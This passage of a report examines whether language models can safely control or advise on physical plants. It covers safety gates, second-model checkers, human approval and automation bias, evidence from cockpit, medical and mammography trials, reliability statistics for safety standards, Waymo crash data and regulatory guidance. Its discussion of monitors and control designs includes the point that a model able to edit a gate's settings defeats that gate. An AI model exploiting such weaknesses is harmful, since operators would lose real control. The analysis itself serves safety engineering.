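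In a later test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the improved gate as a tool. They still caused violations in 9 to 13 of 50 unsafe cases with wrong phase labels, and the gate had approved the request in nearly all of these. Requiring the gate's approval did not reduce the number of violations.

### A second model as checker

A second language model can review commands, or several models can vote on them. This is attractive because a language model, unlike a conventional gate, can interpret a work order or a spoken instruction. How much it helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

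If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. Now suppose the models are always right in four-fifths of cases, and in the remaining fifth, the hard cases, each is wrong half the time. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall. But the majority is wrong in half of the hard cases, which is also 10% overall, so voting brings no improvement.

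In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran a million tests. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Xia cites this result as a warning about gates. Separate teams can find the same parts of a problem difficult, even if they never speak to each other.

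Language models probably have more in common than those programmers did, since developers train them on much of the same text. In the cockpit test, models from different companies made some of the same dangerous errors. With GridMind, a vote would have discarded GPT-5 Mini's 165% and kept the 137% that the other five reported. That might well have removed an error, although Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to confirm it. But all six models used the same solver and network data, so a wrong line rating would have affected all six answers.

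A second model can still be useful. In the air traffic simulation by Andriuškevičius and Sun, Llama 3 70B did far better when three roles, including a verifier, shared the work. But the models also got fresh evidence from the conflict tool, so they didn't depend only on each other's output. Before relying on a second model as a reviewer, a developer should measure how many of the first model's dangerous commands it approves, because its average accuracy doesn't show this.

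*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides by Foo, summarises Sha's earlier argument that dividing development effort among several different versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than how much the versions differ. By this argument, a short program that checks a line's rating against a fresh measurement is a better second safeguard than another large model.

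### When the safety claim can rest on the verified part

The case for these designs is that if a much simpler component keeps the plant safe whatever the language model does, nobody has to prove that the model is reliable. Engineers can verify that component once and don't have to do so again when they replace the model.

Sha points out that aviation already works this way. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle. Language-model systems still rarely have this kind of protection. Al-Refai and colleagues found that limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring was a recurring gap in all four engineering fields they surveyed.

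Under Sha's three conditions, the complex component must be unable to corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. A language model that can edit the gate's settings or the records the gate reads would violate the first condition, even if every command passed through the gate.

The results from TwinGridShield and Xia add two requirements. The listed limits must cover the real dangers, and the data must be accurate enough, preferably with some measurements that don't depend on the model's own sources. There must also be a safe response whenever the check rejects a command, which can be to do nothing if the plant is safe as it is, or to hand over to a fallback controller while the plant is still recoverable.

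Solar export meets this last condition well, because refusing a request normally leaves the voltage unchanged and the only loss is some unused power. Voltage control in a microgrid can also meet it, since a droop controller can take over at any moment. An overloaded line in a large grid often doesn't, because someone has to choose which generators to adjust or which customers to disconnect before the line fails. If no verified program can make that choice, the grid's safety depends on the language model or the operator making it correctly and in time.

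## Human approval of the model's advice

When no verified program can choose a remedy, the language model often proposes one and a person approves it. Suppose a model proposes slowing aircraft B by 40 knots, which would bring it even closer to aircraft A. Approval works as a safeguard only if the controller suspects that the advice may be wrong. Checking the advice requires information that doesn't come from the model, such as the radar picture, and must leave enough time to issue another instruction before the aircraft lose separation in 4.4 minutes. The controller also needs the skill to find a better manoeuvre, because rejecting the advice leaves the original conflict in place.

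People often accept bad advice that they could reject. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the automation hasn't flagged. In an experiment the report describes, 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An approval screen that lets operators accept advice with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it would probably make them less likely to reject wrong advice.

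### What monitoring does to an operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial process can make the operator's remaining work harder. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

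Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing, and some who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

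Engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Since the operator can't redo the computer's work in time, they can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. With a language model, they may judge by how expert the advice sounds, which is a poor guide to whether it is right.

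More reliable models make it harder for operators to stay alert. If an operator approves 20 recommendations a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will see a wrong one about every 50 shifts. If the model improves to one error in 10,000, the interval grows to 500 shifts, or nearly two years at five shifts a week. The total harm may well fall, but the operator gets less practice at catching the errors that remain. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

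The evidence that AI causes people to lose skills is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study of doctors who examined the bowel without AI help. Their polyp detection rate fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in the clinics or the patients caused the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* also describes the evidence as scarce.

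### Two assistants in a simulated cockpit

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 23 pilots in a flight simulator one of two assistants. One was Claude 3 Opus, a language model that pilots could question by voice or text. It could search a library that included the aircraft's manual. The other was LISA, which read the simulated aircraft's instruments and gave short spoken and written warnings without being asked.

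The pilots had to fly a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36 out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado, on a very hot day. On the first flight, the engine was too weak to climb away safely. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right response was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of the pilots with LISA avoided the accident.

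On the second flight, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon. The handbook also required the flaps to be up, contrary to the usual practice in training aircraft. Every pilot with LISA cleared the mountains, but seven of the 11 pilots with the language model crashed, even though the rules allowed two attempts.

Only two of the 11 pilots consulted the model on this flight. It gave both the wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. The error matched what most pilots assumed from their experience with training aircraft, so their approval of the advice gave little independent protection. Arnold and colleagues describe a pilot whose doubts the model had dispelled. The other nine pilots had stopped using the model, so its advice on that flight can't explain five of the seven crashes.

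No group flew without an assistant, so it is unclear whether the language model was worse than no help. LISA had two advantages besides its brevity. The study describes a live feed of instrument readings for LISA but not for the language model, and LISA spoke up unasked, which could help a pilot who hadn't noticed the low engine speed and so had no reason to ask about it.

The researchers built LISA themselves. It drew on accident reports, and the flights imitated real accidents, but the paper doesn't state whether LISA's archive included the reports on those accidents. It also doesn't give the size of the LISA group. If that group was the remaining 12 pilots, 80% of it would be 9.6 people. The results also leave out pilots who declined to fly, although declining was a safe choice. The study shows convincingly that a fluent wrong answer can reinforce a pilot's mistake, but its estimate of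 LISA's benefit is much less reliable.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Medicine has better-controlled evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

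About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with error-free advice named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice did so in 76.1%. The 76.1% figure includes three cases in which the advice was good. If both groups did equally well on those, and the two sets of cases were equally hard, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The study had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from lacking good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

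In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only about half, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases if they could see it and 39% if they couldn't, after statistical adjustment.

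The difference could be due to chance, but the 39% still matters because doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its answer, much as the pilots shared the language model's mistake about flaps. A human approver may therefore miss an error even without automation bias. The assistant helped overall, as the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three listed diagnoses was correct rose from 62% to 75%. One of the three researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.

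A short run of good advice may be enough to build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the ten correct suggestions, but it shows that experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong advice.

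People also reject good advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics lost confidence in a tool that sometimes gave poorly suited answers, and they ignored many of its useful recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

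If operators did the same with 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, they would stop 25 of the wrong ones and also reject about 158 correct ones. Only about one rejection in seven would be justified. Whether their approval made the plant safer would depend on what they did instead in those 158 cases.

### Explanations, citations and confidence

Explanations could help people spot errors if errors in the reasoning are easier to see than errors in the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 radiologists who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

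| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists matching a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points above those without AI. But they agreed with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw little or no explanation. Part of their advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning format still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant benefit in another that used only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

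The ranked list did worst, although doctors routinely use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. The comparison between formats is uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats, and some of the cases may have misled radiologists anyway.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin-disease questions and then saw a model's answer with passages from its sources. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

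In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no cited passage supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and still not establish the diagnosis. The physicians rated the passages themselves, so those who already doubted their answer may have been more willing to see support for another one. The sample is also small, but the difference is large enough that designers shouldn't assume a citation protects the reader from a wrong answer.

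*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedged wording made people accept a model's advice less often without making their decisions more accurate. A confidence display helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Even then, people gave more weight to the accuracy they had observed than to the model's stated confidence. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may therefore pay little attention to a low confidence score on the next one.

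### Radiologists who did better with AI

A large Swedish trial shows that human review can work well with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while the usual two radiologists without it detected 73.8%. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), but that difference could be due to chance.

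The AI was an image detector, not a language model. It sorted the examinations by whether they needed one radiologist or two to read them, and it helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The arrangement also cut their reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

This division of labour may explain the gain. The detector directed the radiologists' second look to the examinations that seemed to need it most. At least one radiologist still read each examination, so radiologists kept practising and could check any suspicious area against the image. A detector may also pick up faint signs that two people with similar training would both miss. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so its results don't show how much each factor contributed.

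Radiologists also had time that an operator may lack, and the image didn't change while they looked at it. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, by contrast, the supposed AI gave a finished rating and was wrong on 30% of the later images. Bad advice can therefore mislead people in mammography too, and the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong and what the person has to do with its output.

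### Judgement first, measurements or alerts

One remedy is to have operators commit to their own answer before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the model's answer first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but those who saw the model's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

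These results are inconclusive about safety, because the model was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. Answering first gives a person a reason to question advice that differs, but it doesn't fully protect them. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers.

The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the model to ignore the clinician's answer did not always work, so software should record the model's answer before showing it the operator's answer. The clinicians took more than ten minutes per case in either order, so a controller with 4.4 minutes would need a much shorter procedure.

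Controllers can check advice more quickly if measurements appear beside it. Next to "slow B by 40 knots", a display could show the predicted miss distance of 1.3 nautical miles and the required five. The controller could reject the advice at a glance, if a separate program calculated the distance from radar data. Such a figure can contradict the model, unlike a passage selected by the model's software. Bainbridge likewise recommended wiring displays of the main process information directly to the plant, so that they keep working when the computer fails. The cockpit equivalent would be to show the handbook's page on flaps instead of a model's summary of it.

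This remedy has less direct evidence than answering first, since none of these trials tested it. It also doesn't help when the display and the model share an error, such as a wrong line rating. It still seems the best of the three when a program can calculate an action's consequences, because it gives the operator a specific reason to refuse.

Limiting the model to alerts removes the risk that its advice will lead someone to make a bad manoeuvre. Air traffic control already works this way. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), today's tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. Controllers choose every manoeuvre themselves, which keeps them in practice. LISA's success only partly supports this design, because LISA also gave pilots instructions on what speed to fly and when to raise the landing gear.

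Alerts have their own form of automation bias, in which people stop looking for problems the system hasn't flagged. Operators who get too many false alarms will also learn to ignore real ones. Alerts leave the hardest part, choosing the remedy, to the operator, which is reasonable for a controller who does it all day but less so for a reactor operator who may face a particular fault once in a career. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical.

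No form of human approval helps with a failure that develops within seconds. Bainbridge argued that a plant where such failures can occur needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

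## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

An automatic response has to be more reliable when its failure would do more harm. Safety standards express this requirement as a permitted failure rate, and for dangerous plants the rate is so low that ordinary testing can't show whether a system meets it.

### The rates that standards ask for

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety systems that contain programmable electronics. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), it covers nearly everything except avionics and medical equipment, and it works by quantifying risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. A safety function is a single protective task, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

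Some of these functions run continuously, and the standard limits how many dangerous failures they can have per hour. Others, such as a reactor's shutdown system, run only in an emergency, and the standard limits the share of emergencies in which they fail.

| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures | Occasional use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 100,000 hours | Under 1 in 10 emergencies |
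| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 1 million hours | Under 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 10 million hours | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 100 million hours | Under 1 in 10,000 |

A rate of one failure in ten million hours means that 1,000 machines running day and night would together have about one failure every 14 months. It doesn't mean that each machine will last ten million hours.

Airliners have a stricter limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many such systems. But the requirement, as they quote it, leaves out software faults.

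### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

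*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a record of this length with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here.

Each model in the simulated cockpit made 219 runs. A model that succeeded in all of them could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of up to 3/219, or 1.4%, which is about one emergency in 73. IEC 61508 doesn't cover cockpits, but on its scale for systems used only occasionally, this result would meet SIL 1 and fall just short of SIL 2, which would take 300 runs without a failure.

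The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than one failure in ten million hours, the limit for SIL 3, a system has to run for 30 million hours without failing. That would take one machine about 3,400 years, or a thousand machines 3.4 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini get much the same answer by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After any period without a failure, such an observer should give even odds that the system will last another period of the same length, so a thousand hours without a failure justify even odds on the next thousand. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds on a million must be almost convinced that the system is reliable enough before the test begins.

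### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to reduce the testing required, the most obvious being to remove bugs. In an experiment they analysed, the chance that a program failed on a given input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to get below one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and just finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the ones that remain rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

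Redundancy doesn't remove the need for impractically long tests. Three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail together if their errors were independent. But shared errors might occur once in ten million hours, and Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need more than 1,000 years for a reasonable chance of seeing one. Engineers therefore have to assume independence at these failure rates, because they can't confirm it by testing.

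Simulation is the most promising way to gather this evidence for a language model, because it can skip the time between decisions. That saves little for a flight control system, which makes ten or more decisions a second, but it saves most of the time for a supervisor that sets targets once an hour. Showing that such a supervisor fails less than once in ten million hours would take 30 million simulated decisions. At eight seconds each, these would take one copy of the model 7.6 years, or 1,000 copies less than three days.

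A reliability claim based on simulated tests is no more trustworthy than the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that doubts about the test set-up and the program that checks the results now matter more than the number of trials. For example, 30 million successful trials give no evidence about how a system handles a stuck valve if the simulator never includes one.

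Standards therefore rely heavily on good development practice, with stricter methods at higher safety levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still didn't agree on what reliability to infer when developers had followed the practices for a given level.

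### Why language models need even more evidence

The rule of three assumes that the test resembles real use, that each trial provides new information and that the system stays the same. All three are less likely to hold for a language model than for most control software.

Suppose a model meets sensor failures in 1% of its decisions and gets 10% of those decisions wrong. It fails once in 1,000 decisions overall. If the test includes no sensor failures, the model could pass 30,000 trials, and the testers would conclude that it fails less than once in 10,000.

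Engineers can guard against surprises in a bridge by loading it more heavily than traffic ever will. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no equivalent test, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. They add that nobody knows how to measure how demanding one environment is compared with another, so a test in one can't predict reliability in the other. A language model accepts almost any text as input, so testers can miss far more combinations. It may also have seen a published benchmark during training.

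When failures cluster, repeated trials provide less evidence than independent ones. The 219 cockpit runs were three attempts at each of 73 tasks. If a model that can do a task once can always do it, the second and third attempts add no evidence, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3/73, or about 4%. Real models were less consistent than this, so the upper limit for a perfect score would be somewhere between 1.4% (3/219) and 4%.

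A language model's answers can also vary with the wording of the prompt, unlike those of a conventional geometric detector, which receives the same coordinates however an operator phrases the question. At Half Moon Bay, adding worked examples to the prompt made Mistral miss nearly all the dangers. A model that passes a test can therefore fail when an operator words the question differently from the testers. Software that always writes the prompt in the same format would remove much of this variation, but the operator would lose the free conversation that makes a language model attractive as an adviser.

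Updates are the hardest of these problems to solve, because a test provides evidence only about the version tested. Even 1,000 machines running continuously would need 3.4 years to reach 30 million hours, and leading developers release new models several times a year. A plant could keep one version and test that, but it would miss later improvements, including safer behaviour.

Testers also cannot assume that earlier evidence still holds after a small repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can worsen a safety-critical program, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix hasn't made it worse. Retraining a language model to correct one mistake changes the parameters that also produce all its other answers.

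A good track record helps only modestly. If all of a developer's *n* earlier products met their reliability target, and there is no other evidence, their formula for the chance that the next one will too is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Ten safe updates in a row would therefore give the eleventh a 92% chance of being safe, which is too low to justify connecting it to a reactor.

### Spreading the claim over the whole system

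These numbers would be fatal to most uses of language models in control if the model had to meet the required rate alone. It may not have to, when a verified part of the system keeps the plant safe. Suppose the model gives one dangerous command in 1,000 hours and a safety gate misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the gate's misses are independent of the model's errors, a dangerous command reaches the plant once in

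1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million hours

By the rule of three, testers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours of operation without a failure, which would take about four months on one machine. They could support the second by sending the gate 30,000 dangerous commands, if it blocks them all. Each figure would have its own 5% risk of error, but both tests are feasible.

The multiplication is invalid if the model and the gate rely on the same wrong record, and it leaves out dangers caused by the model doing nothing. The 30,000 commands also have to resemble the ones the model would actually give.

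A small enough gate may also need less testing, because engineers can examine all of it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. But reliability requirements have risen. The limit for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, was one failure in ten million demands, while the limit for the EPR, a newer type of reactor proposed for Britain, was one in a billion.

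### Human operators as the yardstick

People don't meet such rates either. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets where its cars operate. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is one crash in about 13,000 hours, or 750 times the SIL 3 limit. The figure includes crashes the driver didn't cause, so the rate of driver errors that injure people is lower, but it is very unlikely to be 750 times lower.

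A fairly reliable machine can save lives in tasks where people make many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the existing risk. Similarly, it would be a mistake to reject every language model that falls short of SIL 3 if the alternative were a less reliable person.

Comparing a language model's error rate with that of human air traffic controllers is fair only if both do the same task, their errors are counted by the same rules, and the comparison includes how those errors combine. One controller's fatigue doesn't make controllers at other centres tired, but a single language model running at all 22 of the FAA's en route centres could make the same mistake at several of them on the same day. The model could therefore cause much worse accidents even if its average error rate equalled the controllers'.

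If even the human rate is too high for the danger involved, someone has to decide what to do without proof. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) list three choices: deploy the system with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think nobody should overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

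### Evidence from a fleet in use

Waymo's cars show how much evidence a large fleet can produce. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, in five metropolitan areas. By the company's count, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The published figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance.

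*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, supports the main result. IIHS used federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, and excluded duplicates and minor scrapes that a person wouldn't report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also found that no other company published its driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated.

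California then took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

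The two records are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is evidence about city streets. The November incidents would not have counted as injury crashes anyway, because nobody was hurt. A low crash rate on familiar roads was little help in predicting how the cars would behave at a freeway closure. An average per mile also does not show when errors cluster, as they did when three cars made the same error at the same place.

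According to Sataua, similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause, after which Waymo made corrections and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. The corrections did not stop the cars from entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by a system that differs from today's.

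At an average of 20 miles an hour, this fleet's 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. That is less than half of the 30 million hours SIL 3 would need, and the fleet's hours were not free of failures. Few plants have thousands of copies of a system that can accumulate hours in parallel. If one copy of a language model ran around the clock at each of the 22 en route centres, reaching 30 million hours would take 156 years.

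Gathering evidence from live use also exposes people to the errors the evidence is meant to find. Researchers could avoid this by recording the model's advice without showing it to anyone, then comparing it with what the controllers did. But this would be only an open-loop test, because the advice would not affect the system being controlled.

### Examining an AI like a trainee controller

Counting failures uses little of the information in a test. An experienced examiner who watches a controller for half an hour also sees narrow escapes, late decisions and plans that worked by luck. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (January 2026) applied this kind of assessment to software by adapting the five-month basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, gives its trainees. The course content follows the British regulator's requirements.

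The researchers rebuilt the exercises in a simulator. Developers could practise on about 30 of them, but the examination exercises stayed hidden, as they do for trainees. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour sessions. Instructors reported on its safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor marked each of these satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The examination left out radio communication, the skill at which language models do best.

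Hawk follows rules that came from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to plan each aircraft's path, so neither agent is a language model. In the first round, in January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. In August, after its developers had worked through the examiners' comments, Hawk passed in every area except safety.

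Neither agent let two aircraft come too close, so a simulator that counted only losses of separation would have given both full marks. The instructors failed Hawk on safety because it gave one unsafe instruction and neglected to ensure separation six times. Ensuring separation means leaving the aircraft in a state that stays safe even if the controller gives no further instruction and the wind or a pilot's response differs from what was expected.

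Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is only enough to show, by the rule of three, that the agent has fewer than two an hour. Nearly all of the useful evidence therefore came from the examiners' judgement, which is fairly consistent. When at least seven instructors marked each of 19 recorded sessions, the average rank correlation between them was 0.59, and they agreed as much about agents as about human trainees.

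A pass would still be weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a person. Examiners can assume that a trainee who handles three difficult sessions well has understood the job and will notice if a screen freezes. Language models can be excellent at one task and fail at an easier, closely related one, so three sessions are a less reliable sample of their abilities. The examination is better suited to finding unsafe habits, and in Hawk's case it found six examples in an hour and a half.

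### What authorities require and advise

The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes an AI system, including a language model, as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. The Act sets no failure rate, and it leaves most of the detail for civil aircraft to aviation law.

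Aviation regulators have started with less autonomous systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers software that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. The US FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. A language model with fixed weights is the first kind, but replacing it every few months raises many of the same difficulties as the second.

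The most direct official advice on language models is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies from the United States and five allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and power stations. The guidance concludes that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible data.

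CISA's guidance leaves room for other uses. It describes predictive models as typical of the levels close to the equipment, and language models as typical of business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The guidance encourages operators to send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. Operators should also limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and have a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance also recommends asking suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice and to let operators switch AI features off.

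This advice is not binding. It also relies on the human in the loop, who may accept wrong recommendations or lose the skill to notice them. The agencies list both dangers and suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.
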